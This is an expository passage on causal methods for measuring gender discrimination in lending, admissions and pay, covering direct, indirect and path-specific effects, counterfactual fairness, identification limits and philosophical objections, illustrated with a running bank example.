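| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. But half of the men applied to departments A and B, which were easy to get into, compared with only 7% of the women. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, 43% of the women and 39% of the men would have been admitted.

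In a causal diagram, department choice is a mediator between gender and admission, just as occupation is for the bank. The order of the changes matters even more here. If the six departments had treated their female applicants as they treated men, they would have admitted about 30% of the women, the same as they did, so the direct effect is roughly zero and the whole gap of 14 points is indirect. If they had instead treated their male applicants as they treated women, they would have admitted 51.5% of the men rather than 44.5%, so the direct effect is 7 points against men and the indirect effect is 21 points against women. Most of the difference between the two calculations comes from department A, which favoured women by 20 points but had nearly eight times as many male applicants as female ones.

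Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use the same 14 points to show how little a gap reveals about its causes. In their simplified model, the university has only arts and science departments, and

gap = α + λβ

where α is the extra chance of admission that comes from being a man, λ is how much more often men apply to science, and β is the extra chance of admission in science. With no direct effect (α = 0), λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 points. It would also be 14 points if men and women applied to the same departments and every department favoured men by 14 points.

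### Why the reversal does not clear the university

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women. This conclusion depends on the assumption that women and men who applied to the same department were equally qualified, which they saw enormous practical difficulties in testing. If it took unusual ability or determination for a woman to apply to an engineering department in 1973, the women who applied may have been stronger candidates than the men. Equal admission rates would then be evidence of discrimination.

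Opposite biases in different departments can also cancel out in an average. Over the five years to 1973, one humanities department and one professional school admitted significantly fewer women than expected. One fell short by 16 women (29%) and the other by 40 (7%). In one case, Bickel and colleagues thought a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men, had probably lowered the share of women for a time.

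The university may also have influenced where women applied. A department could discourage them through its reputation, its advertising or its treatment of the women already there. Bickel and colleagues put more weight on earlier education, writing that socialisation and schooling "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The departments that required more mathematics were easier to enter, but fewer women had the preparation for them. The admissions committees may therefore not have been at fault, but a university also decides how much money each field gets and how many students that field can take.

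*Fair Enough?* (2023) uses the Berkeley case to distinguish two checks an auditor could run on an admissions model. The first changes the applicant's gender but keeps the department the same, which measures only the direct effect. The second also lets the department change in response to gender, which measures the direct and indirect effects together. An auditor who runs only the first check assumes that department choice is an acceptable reason for women to be admitted at a lower rate.

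### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Most decisions involve several mediators. Career breaks, for example, may affect an applicant's occupation and also count against her directly, because the loan form asks about unbroken employment. A *path-specific effect* is the effect of gender along only some arrows of the diagram. Pearl defines it by letting a change of gender pass along the chosen arrows, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change. To isolate the path from gender through career breaks and then occupation, we would imagine a woman with the occupation she would have had if her career breaks had been a man's. The bank would still treat her as a woman, and her form would still show her own breaks. Even without confounding, data can't always establish the size of such an effect.

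Measuring the effect of gender along a path doesn't determine whether that effect is fair. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, lets the user decide which paths are unacceptable. The method then fits a model under the constraint that the effect of gender along those paths is zero or close to it. A lender might mark the direct path from gender to loan approval and the path through career breaks as unacceptable, but not the path through occupation.

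Judging every path separately is tedious, so Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask the user to label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that gender influences in a way the user accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if gender influences it along any path without a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's view because it treats all influence of gender as suspect until someone justifies it.

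The opposite, "benevolent" view accepts all influence of gender unless it passes through a *proxy*. In this scheme a proxy is a variable that gender affects and that, in the user's view, should not affect the decision. The definition asks whether the decision would stay the same if someone set the proxy to a different value:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

R is the prediction, P is the proxy, and "do" means setting the proxy's value from outside instead of observing it. Unlike the measures in the second section, the label "proxy" or "resolving variable" is the user's judgement. One lender could call occupation a resolving variable and another a proxy, and no data would show that either was wrong.

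Deleting a proxy may not remove its influence. Suppose a lender treats occupation as a proxy but wants to keep income as a feature, and a well-paid occupation raises a person's income by £20,000. If the lender deletes occupation, the £20,000 remains in the income figure. Kilbertus and colleagues would subtract it, so that a salary of £50,000 in a well-paid occupation counts the same as £30,000 in a low-paid one. To do this, the lender would have to know the true effect of occupation on income. The lender couldn't use the average income difference between the two occupations, because it also reflects the larger share of men in well-paid jobs.

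Removing unresolved discrimination is harder still if the model can't use gender. Suppose gender affects income both through occupation, which the lender accepts, and in other ways, which it doesn't. A model that uses each applicant's gender can correct for only the unacceptable part. Kilbertus and colleagues show that without gender, the lender generally has to give up the acceptable part of income as well.

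*PopResume* (2026) applies a similar division to AI systems that screen résumés. It sorts the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies, and measures the effect through each group. The two groups can influence each other, so the results depend on which one the analyst changes first. *PopResume* therefore averages over both orders. Doing the same for the bank would give 14.5 points direct and 7.5 indirect. The two categories are based on ideas from US employment law, but *PopResume* leaves open whether an effect through either group is fair, because that depends on the legal and social setting.

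### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter rule with no exceptions for acceptable mediators. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with features x and gender a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every possible prediction y and every other gender a′. In words, the prediction for this applicant would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different and everything that gender affects had changed as well. To check this, an analyst first estimates the applicant's background characteristics from the record, then changes the gender in the causal model, and finally recalculates the features and the prediction. The simplest way to pass is to use only variables that gender doesn't affect.

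Leaving out the protected attribute can make a model unfair, as with the blind models in the third section. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race. People of that race are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges them, while a linear model that also includes race does not.

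In the bank example, suppose all applicants once queued for well-paid jobs in an order unrelated to gender. Employers gave these jobs to the first 60% of the men but only the first 30% of the women, so 30 of the 70 women in low-paid occupations would have had well-paid ones if they had been men. The lender must not use occupation directly, but it may use occupation and gender together to estimate each person's place in the queue. A woman with a well-paid job was probably nearer the front than a man with one, because she had to be in the first 30% and he only had to be in the first 60%.

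Fitting past approvals to these estimated places gives the following scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid occupation | 67% | 75% |
| Low-paid occupation | 42% | 49% |
| Average | 57% | 57% |

The average gap has gone, but women now score higher than men with the same job. The scores are also rough, because two occupation groups reveal little about a person's place in the queue. A woman in the middle of the queue has a low-paid job and scores 49%, whereas as a man she would have had a well-paid job and scored 67%, so the prediction still isn't counterfactually fair for her. A finer measure, such as income, would reduce this problem.

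Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex and 0.894 for one that left them out. Two counterfactually fair models were slightly less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. For sex, even the ordinary models were close to counterfactually fair, because sex had hardly any effect on earlier grades or exam scores in the causal model. The loss of accuracy could be much larger in lending, where features such as occupation and working hours differ more between women and men.

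Lending also raises the question of who should bear that cost. Kusner and colleagues imagine prejudiced employers who turn down qualified people from a protected group, some of whom then default on loans because they have no job. Even a perfect prediction of default would be unfair by their definition, because group membership is one of the causes of default. A lender could base its decisions on qualifications instead, but it would then lend to some people who can't repay because an employer unfairly rejected them.

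Researchers also dispute whether causal models are necessary. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. In tests on several datasets, two simple methods that preserved the ranking of people within each group did better than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

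Meeting one of the two criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A lender that approved the front half of the men's queue and the back half of the women's would approve equal shares of men and women, yet every applicant would have got the opposite decision as a member of the other sex. Conversely, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out, a prediction that gender doesn't influence can still correlate with gender.

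### Spurious effects and the income gap in census data

That correlation can arise from the way people enter the data. Suppose the bank had advertised its loans in places that attracted younger women and older men, and it approved older people more often. Gender doesn't cause age, but women would still have a lower approval rate. In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim named this the *spurious effect* and showed how to divide an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. In the notation of *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), adapted to the bank, the spurious effect is

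P(Y(woman) = 1 | man) − P(Y(woman) = 1 | woman)

This is the gap that would remain between the men and the women in the data if all of them had lived as women.

Direct, indirect and spurious effects can mask one another. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small hiring-style example in which the direct effect is one-sixth against women, the indirect effect is zero and the spurious effect is one-sixth in women's favour. The survey also notes that this three-way split is limited because the indirect effect lumps fair and unfair paths together.

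To make the split easier to use, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, in which the analyst only has to sort the variables into four groups. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) fills it in for the salaries of US government employees, using census data from 2018:

| Group in the diagram | Variables | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Gender | To the mediators and to salary |
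| Confounders | Age, race, nationality | To the mediators and to salary; correlated with gender |
| Mediators | Marital and family status, education, details of work | To salary |
| Outcome | Salary | None |

The indirect effect of gender on actual salaries was significant, but the spurious effect was not. *Mind the Gap* (2024) used the same data for a hypothetical case in which a government uses a model to award starting bonuses. The direct and indirect effects both favoured men. Part of the direct effect came from converting the model's scores into yes-or-no decisions, which also widened the gap in the bank's blind model from 8.9 to 30 points.

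*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives figures for Adult, the older census dataset, where the outcome is whether a person has a low income. It uses two equations:

observed gap = total effect + spurious effect

total effect = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change

Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. The direct effect was about 16 points, so the indirect and spurious effects together contributed only about 3.

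Those 16 points, like the unexplained part of a pay gap, can't be read as discrimination. The "direct" effect includes every route from gender to income that the diagram leaves out, such as career breaks, which the Adult dataset doesn't record. The figure also depends on the assumed diagram. And no single person or institution sets everyone's income, so even a correct estimate of the direct effect would not identify who was responsible.

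### Newer applications to credit

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) applies these methods to mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, though for race, not gender. Lenders denied applicants from the disadvantaged group 7.9 percentage points more often. The direct effect was 1.9 points and the indirect effect was 6.1. The largest indirect path ran through the debt-to-income ratio (2.4 points), followed by credit score (1.6), income (1.4) and the size of the loan relative to the home's value (0.7).

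These are *interventional* effects, which are calculated by giving people incomes drawn at random from the other group's distribution, rather than by asking what each person's income would have been in that group. The split among the four paths is less reliable than the split between direct and indirect effects, because it comes from multiplying regression coefficients and scaling the results to fit the total. *Decomposing Discrimination* goes too far in equating the indirect effect with unlawful disparate impact, because a lender can defend a neutral rule by showing a business need for it.

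These figures are all averages, which can hide harm to individuals. Kusner and colleagues point out that the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half of the population and in favour of the other half. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) therefore measures the share of people who would be worse off, and splits that share into direct and indirect parts. The data usually give only a range for it. At the bank, 46% of applicants would get a loan as women and 68% as men, so at least 22% would get one as a man but not as a woman. That share could be as high as 54% if some people would get a loan only as a woman.

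### What each criterion would let a lender do with occupation

| Criterion | Use of occupation | Gap in the bank's average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Allowed, if it counts equally for women and men | 6 to 9 points |
| No effect along unacceptable paths | Allowed, if the lender accepts the path through occupation | 6 to 9 points, or none |
| No unresolved discrimination | Allowed, if the lender labels occupation resolving | 6 to 9 points, or none |
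| No proxy discrimination | Forbidden, if the lender labels occupation a proxy; its effect on other features must go too | None, or 6 to 9 points |
| Counterfactual fairness | Allowed only for estimating what gender did not affect | None |

The figure falls between 6 and 9 points, depending on whether the lender applies the women's approval rates to everyone, the men's rates, or something in between. The gap disappears if the lender is barred from using occupation, because occupation is the only feature in the example and everyone would then get the same score.

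Three of the five criteria thus depend on a label or judgement that the lender may supply, and lenders have a reason to be generous in supplying it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) found that removing the indirect effect of gender from salary predictions on the 2018 census data reduced accuracy more than removing the direct or the spurious effect did. If the same holds for loans, a lender would lose the most accuracy by removing the effect that runs through occupation.

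Counterfactual fairness leaves less room for such choices, but it requires the lender to use gender and to score women above men with the same job. It also doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. If the bank approved everyone with a counterfactually adjusted score above 50%, it would approve all the well-paid applicants and nobody else, and the gap in approval rates would again be 30 points.

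## Why data often cannot separate direct from indirect effects

The bank's direct effect of 13 points and indirect effect of 6 depend on assumptions that its files can't confirm. An effect is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Huber (2015), in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps*, shows that the usual way of splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts implicitly assumes a causal model that is probably too simple. Huber and Solovyeva, in *On the sensitivity of wage gap decompositions*, applied five methods with different assumptions to the same US survey and found that the sizes of the two parts generally changed with the method.

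### Different causal diagrams can fit the same data

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two very different scenarios that produce identical data. Applied to gender and lending, the first scenario is one in which men repay more often than women for unrecorded reasons, and a person's financial record reflects whether they tend to repay. The most accurate score adds 1 point to a man's financial record and subtracts 1 from a woman's. In the second scenario, men have higher incomes, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is income itself.

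In the scenario where the lender adds points for men, a man with a financial record of 0.5 and a woman with a record of 2.5 would both score 1.5. In the income scenario, both would have an income of 1.5 on the same scale. People who score 1.5 have a 95% chance of repaying in either scenario, and each gender's spread of scores is the same in both. So an auditor who has only scores, repayments and genders can't tell whether the lender adds points for being a man. Knowing the features hardly helps unless someone also finds out what they mean and what causes them, because the numbers fit both diagrams.

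Kilbertus and colleagues used this example to prove that no test based only on observed data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. However, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that the two scenarios match only because of an exact numerical coincidence. With slightly different numbers, an auditor with all the features and enough data could tell these two diagrams apart.

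In the bank's files, gender, occupation and approval are all related, and any two of them remain related among people who share the third. So even if we rule out coincidences, every diagram with an arrow between each pair and no loops fits the data equally well. We draw the arrow from occupation to approval because we know from outside the data that people have their jobs before they apply.

### Hidden causes of both occupation and approval

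Suppose that half of the women and half of the men have rich parents, who help them into well-paid careers. The loan officers see the family's savings on bank statements, but the analyst's file doesn't include them. The officers approve 80% of applicants with rich parents and 40% of the others, and they ignore gender and occupation. With the usual 60 men and 30 women in well-paid occupations, the decisions could look like this:

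| | Men | Men approved | Women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid, rich parents | 40 | 32 | 25 | 20 |
| Well-paid, other parents | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Low-paid, rich parents | 10 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| Low-paid, other parents | 30 | 12 | 45 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The bank approves 60% of each sex, and gender has no effect on its decisions. But an analyst who compares people in the same occupation will find that it approved women at a higher rate than men, 73% against 67% among the well-paid and 54% against 50% among the low-paid. The formula for the natural direct effect gives 5 percentage points in favour of women.

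The error arises because occupation is a collider, meaning that both gender and parents' wealth affect it. Women found it harder to get well-paid jobs, so those who did were more likely to have had help from rich parents. Among people in the same occupation, women are therefore more likely than men to have rich parents, which raises their chance of approval. If the officers had approved women 5 points less often than men with the same parents, that gap would have cancelled out the error, and the analyst would have found no direct effect.

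In this example, the overall gap is still correct, but its division into direct and indirect effects is wrong. *Bounds on direct and indirect effects under treatment/mediator endogeneity and outcome attrition* (Huber and Lafférs, 2020) notes that this can happen even in a randomised experiment, because randomising the treatment doesn't randomise the mediator.

### Data on people who were already chosen

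A bank usually knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. Suppose that, among both male and female applicants, half have a 4% risk of default and half have a 16% risk. If the bank lends to all the men but only to the safer women, 10% of its male borrowers and 4% of its female borrowers will default. Gender then appears to have a 6-point effect on default, although it has none among the applicants.

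Pay studies have a similar problem because they include wages only for people with jobs. *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force* (Blau, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) explains that the error can go in either direction. If low-paid men stop working, the average wage of the remaining men rises and the pay gap looks wider. If women who can earn high wages take jobs, the gap looks narrower, even though no employer has changed its offers.

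One solution is to study only people who are almost certain to work. But in an earlier study that did this, 98% of the women had an advanced degree and 76% had never married, so its results may not apply to most women. Blau and colleagues instead used a survey that follows the same people over time, so they could often fill in a missing wage with one from a neighbouring year. They then had to estimate wages for at most 10% of men and 20% of women of prime working age.

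In 2015, the median wage women could get was an estimated 21.5% below men's, and 18.6% below after adjustment for characteristics such as education and experience. The main methods of correcting for selection gave more similar results as more actual wages were added to the data, so the choice of assumptions mattered less.

### Occupations with almost no women or no men

An analyst can compare women and men in an occupation only if both work in it. Nearly all US preschool teachers are women, so a file of 100 such applicants might include three men, and changing one decision would shift the men's approval rate by 33 percentage points. The comparison gets harder the better an occupation predicts gender, because there are fewer people of one gender to compare with the other.

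Suppose no women in well-paid occupations had applied to the bank. We could still calculate the natural direct effect, because it requires only the men's approval rate in the occupations that women have. It would be 50% − 40%, or 10 points. But we couldn't calculate the natural indirect effect, because we wouldn't know how often the bank would approve women in well-paid occupations.

A regression would still produce an estimate if the analyst assumed that a well-paid job raises women's chances of approval as much as men's. In the bank's original files, that assumption would have led to a predicted approval rate of 70% for well-paid women, but the actual rate was 60%.

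The alternative is to leave out the groups where comparison is impossible. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025), a study of more than 500,000 people looking for work through Japan's public employment offices, excluded groups that were over 99.9% male from its adjusted comparison. Women wanted wages 17.6% lower than men did before adjustment, and 14.8% lower than men of similar age who wanted similar jobs in the same region. The adjusted figure doesn't apply to the excluded groups, where women may face the greatest barriers.

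### Noisy measures of qualification

Suppose an employer pays people strictly according to their true skill, but an analyst knows only their scores on a skills test, which also depend on luck. If the men are more skilled on average, a regression of pay on test score and gender will show men earning more than women with the same score, even though the employer doesn't discriminate. The false gender coefficient is

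β(1 − r)Δ

- β is the extra pay for each point of true skill.
- r is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores among people of the same gender that comes from true skill.
- Δ is the men's average true skill minus the women's.

With β = 1, r = 0.8 and Δ = 5, the coefficient is 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1. If we measure pay in thousands of pounds, men appear to earn £1,000 a year more than equally qualified women.

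Suppose the men's average skill is 60 and the women's is 55. Men who score 60 have an average true skill of 60. But 60 is above the women's average, and some of the women who score it were lucky, so their average true skill is 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 59. The employer correctly pays these men £60,000 and these women £59,000 on average. If the women were more skilled than the men, the false coefficient would have the opposite sign and could hide real discrimination against them.

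This problem led to a dispute in economics and statistics over *reverse regression*. Ordinary regression compares the pay of women and men with the same qualifications, while reverse regression compares the qualifications of women and men with the same pay. If the women are better qualified, the employer seems to have underpaid them. Delores Conway and Harry Roberts argued for the method in 1983. Reverse regression often showed little discrimination against women, or even discrimination against men, in data where ordinary regression had shown that women were underpaid.

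Reverse regression gives the right answer in the example. Everyone who earns £60,000 has a true skill of 60, so women and men at that pay have the same average test score. But in 1984 the economist Arthur Goldberger showed that the method can fail under other assumptions. Suppose the test measures skill perfectly, but luck accounts for 20% of the variation in pay among people of the same gender. Men would then have 1 more point of skill on average than women with the same pay. Ordinary regression would correctly find no discrimination, but reverse regression would wrongly suggest discrimination against men.

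If luck affects both pay and test scores, and men are more skilled on average, the true gap lies between the two regressions' estimates. An analyst can report that range but needs outside evidence about the test's reliability to narrow it.

Work experience is often badly measured too. Blau and colleagues point out that two large US surveys, the Current Population Survey and the American Community Survey, don't record how long people have worked. Analysts often estimate experience from age and education, which overstates it for anyone who took a career break. Because more women than men take breaks, this error can make women look underpaid for their experience. The formula above doesn't cover this case, because it holds only when errors are unrelated to gender.

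### Paths that data cannot separate

Some effects are impossible to calculate even with perfect measurements of every variable. One example is the path-specific effect from the previous section, which runs from gender through career breaks and then occupation. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proved that neither observational data nor experiments can generally reveal such an effect.

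Separating the effects is difficult because a woman's form has to show her own career breaks while her occupation reflects the breaks she would have taken as a man. Avin and colleagues call a variable like career breaks a *recanting witness* because it has to take different values on the two paths, like a witness who changes their story.

Suppose two-thirds of women and one-third of men take career breaks. The table, adapted from their proof, shows two possible explanations.

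| Would take a career break | If gender changes everyone's choice | If gender changes a third of people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only as a woman | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only as a man | 1/3 | 0 |
| Either way | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither way | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose also that a break always leads to a low-paid job, and that a lender rejects only people who have both a break on the form and a low-paid job. It approves the third of women who didn't take a break. If each woman kept her own break record but had the job that would have followed from her choice about breaks as a man, the lender would reject only women who would take a break as either gender. If gender changes everyone's choice, there are no such women, so approvals rise to 100% and the effect is 67 points. If gender changes only a third of people's choices, approvals rise to 67% and the effect is 33 points. Even an experiment that could assign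 gender at random would show only the shares of women and men who take breaks, which are the same in both columns.

Some effects along particular paths can still be calculated. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that if there are no hidden variables, an effect along chosen paths is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness. The lender could calculate the direct effect of gender, the effect through occupation that bypasses career breaks, and the combined effect of all paths through breaks. It couldn't divide that combined effect between the form and the occupation. Avin and colleagues note that linear models avoid this problem, but a linear model assumes that a break on the form lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points in every occupation, which is false for this lender.

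*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a substitute that replaces the career breaks on one path with breaks drawn at random from people in the relevant group. This substitute can be calculated without knowing what the same person would have done both as a woman and as a man. In the example, the lender would reject 44% of women if their occupations followed from breaks drawn at random from women, and 22% if the breaks were drawn from men, so the effect would be 22 percentage points. This understates the effect on actual women, which is at least 33 points under either explanation in the table. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses cases where the witness is missing from the data.

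### Gender guessed from first names

Lenders often don't record gender, so auditors may have to infer it from first names, as in the audit of the online lender. Suppose an auditor mislabels 10% of the bank's men as women and 10% of its women as men. The approval rates would be 65.8% for people labelled as men and 48.2% for people labelled as women. The gap would appear as 17.6 points instead of 22, because each labelled group would include some people of the other gender.

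If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them. An applicant with a typical woman's name has a 90% chance of being a woman, and one with a typical man's name has a 10% chance. Dividing 17.6 by the difference, 0.8, gives the correct 22 points. But this works only if the officers treat mislabelled people like others of their gender. Errors may also be concentrated in certain groups. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of "Juan", a man's name in Spanish but also the Latin-letter spelling of a Chinese character common in women's names.

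Whether a gender label is wrong also depends on the research question. If a recruiter reads only a CV and takes a woman called Alex for a man, discrimination at that stage depends on the recruiter's impression. Dong and Wang therefore recommend asking recruiters which gender they perceive from a name and building the labels from their answers. Lists of babies' names record sex at birth, which may differ from both perceived gender and a person's own identity.

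Dong and Wang consider inferring gender illegitimate to some degree in every case, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and a wrong label can harm transgender and nonbinary people in particular. But they argue that inferred labels can give a valid estimate of how an institution treats women and men as groups. Auditors should use these labels only if there is no reasonable alternative, such as linking to records where people stated their own gender, and should not use them to draw conclusions about individuals.

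That is a reasonable defence of an audit like the one of the online lender, which needed only group averages, but it wouldn't justify a lender using the same labels to set each applicant's interest rate. Dong and Wang also stress that the method is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, because the labels usually leave them out or misclassify them.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

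Data that can't determine the exact size of an effect may still limit its range. In the career-break example, only a third of men take breaks, so at most a third of people would take one whether they were men or women. The effect must therefore be between 33 and 67 points. These limits are called *bounds*, and here they are narrow enough to show that the effect is substantial.

Huber and Lafférs calculated bounds for the explained and unexplained parts of the US gender pay gap in 2000, among people who had been 14 to 22 in 1979. They weighted each person using estimated probabilities, such as the probability that someone with a given job and education is a woman. They then allowed these probabilities to be wrong by a chosen amount, so that an estimate of 50% might stand for anything from 45% to 55%, and searched for the smallest and largest effects within those limits. They found that leaving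 out a confounder that predicts gender as strongly as either of the two strongest mediators could make all the effects statistically insignificant.

Analysts use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. The bank's original direct effect was 13 points. If having rich parents raises an applicant's chance of approval by 40 points, then rich parents would have to be 32.5 percentage points more common among the men than among the women in the same occupation to account for the whole effect, since 0.325 × 40 = 13. An analyst may not know how many applicants have rich parents, but can judge whether such a large difference is plausible.

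*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Americans who have jobs but don't report their wages. The data came from the 2016 American Community Survey and covered 297,178 college graduates and 372,728 people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma. Correcting for missing wages increased the adjusted pay gap from about 9% to 12% among the college graduates, and from 13% to 16% among the others.

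A hidden cause could eliminate the gap among college graduates only if it explained at least 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and the tendency to report them. Bjelac and colleagues consider such a cause implausible. Leaving out marital status, the most influential group of recorded features, changed the estimated gap by only about half a percentage point.

This is good evidence that unreported wages don't create the gap. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination, because the analysis assumes that the hidden cause is unrelated to gender among people with the same recorded features. Actual work experience, which the survey doesn't record, probably violates that assumption. Another method of correcting for missing wages also gave a gap of about 14% for college graduates, so the choice of method mattered almost as much as correcting at all.

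### Asking about a single decision

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) studies prosecutors in a large US county who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. The police may have discriminated in making arrests, so the arrested women and men may differ. But Gaebler and colleagues asked only whether prosecutors would have decided differently if they had perceived the same arrested person as the other gender. The arrest comes before that perception, so the prosecutor's bias didn't cause it.

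Their main assumption, *subset ignorability*, is that among arrested people with the same recorded features, gender is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the person appeared to be a man, or if the person appeared to be a woman. This holds if the analyst has all the information that influenced the prosecutor, even without everything that influenced the police. The data must also include both women and men with similar cases, which the analyst can check.

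The same approach would help with the bank. An analyst who asks only whether officers treated women and men differently when their files were the same doesn't need to know why the applicants have the jobs they have. In the earlier example, parents' wealth caused an error because the officers saw the family's savings and the analyst didn't. If the analyst had compared applicants with the same savings as well as the same occupation, the comparison would have correctly shown no direct effect.

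Gaebler and colleagues examined 34,871 felony arrests from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history and other details, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely than women to be charged (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 3.7 points).

The data left out some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence. An omitted factor as influential as criminal history couldn't have reversed the result, but one as influential as the alleged offence might have come close. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived gender had a limited effect on charging decisions in that county. The estimate doesn't include any discrimination in the arrests, and measuring that would require data on people whom the police considered arresting but let go.

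## Whether gender can be changed while everything else stays fixed

The bank's direct effect of 13 points compares each woman with a counterpart who is a man but has the same occupation. The study of prosecutors by Gaebler and colleagues makes a similar comparison, asking how a prosecutor would have treated the same arrested person after taking them for the other gender. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that such comparisons make sense. Their argument runs as follows:

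1. A direct effect of gender compares a person with a counterpart who differs only in gender.
2. The jobs, pay and roles that go with being a woman or a man are part of what gender is in a society.
3. Nobody can therefore differ from another person in gender and in nothing else, so the counterpart doesn't exist and the direct effect is undefined.

If this is right, better data won't help, because there is no effect size to discover. The effects in the previous section do have a size, though we may be unable to discover it.

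### No causation without manipulation

An older objection reaches a similar conclusion without the second premise. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation", meaning that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. On this view, a teacher's coaching can cause a woman to do well in an exam, because the teacher could have chosen not to coach her. But Holland thought that saying she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men on average.

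Another difficulty is that we can't change an applicant's gender only at the moment of a loan decision, because being a woman has already affected her schooling, job and income. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, compares this with asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. We can't change who was inaugurated without also changing the election before it.

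Pearl and others have replied that the question can be meaningful even if nobody can carry out the experiment, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees. A more useful lesson from Holland is that "the effect of gender" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* distinguishes three things people might mean by saying that being female causes discrimination in hiring. They might mean that changing an applicant's sex, but not her qualifications, would change her chances of being hired. They might mean that changing the employer's belief about her gender would change them. Or they might mean that the gap between women and men would shrink if new laws and customs ended biased practices. These claims describe different experiments, which would probably give different results.

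### Gender as more than a trait

The second premise comes from social constructivism, the view that social practices make categories such as gender what they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it with a religious example. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what being Catholic consists of, rather than a cause of it, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than causing it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves hydroxide, which behaves differently, rather than the same molecule with one feature changed.

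Causal diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one arrow without changing the others. In the Berkeley case, an analyst imagines women choosing departments as men do, while admissions staff react to a woman's application as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman at a university. If equal numbers of women and men applied to study mathematics, being a woman would mean something different to admissions staff.

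They also argue that discrimination would not be a distinctive wrong if sex were only a bodily trait. Suppose an admissions officer turns down people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but it doesn't add to a wider pattern of disadvantage. Sex is different because it already affects people's careers, pay and standing. So the direct effect is worth worrying about because of the patterns that analysts set aside as "indirect effects".

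This argument is strongest against calculations that imagine changing a whole society. The bank's indirect effect of 6 points assumes that the officers would still approve 60% of women with well-paid jobs if twice as many women had such jobs. But the officers might well stop seeing those women as unusual and approve more of them. Kohler-Hausmann makes the same criticism of a proposal to estimate the health gap that would remain if Black and white Americans had the same family and neighbourhood circumstances.

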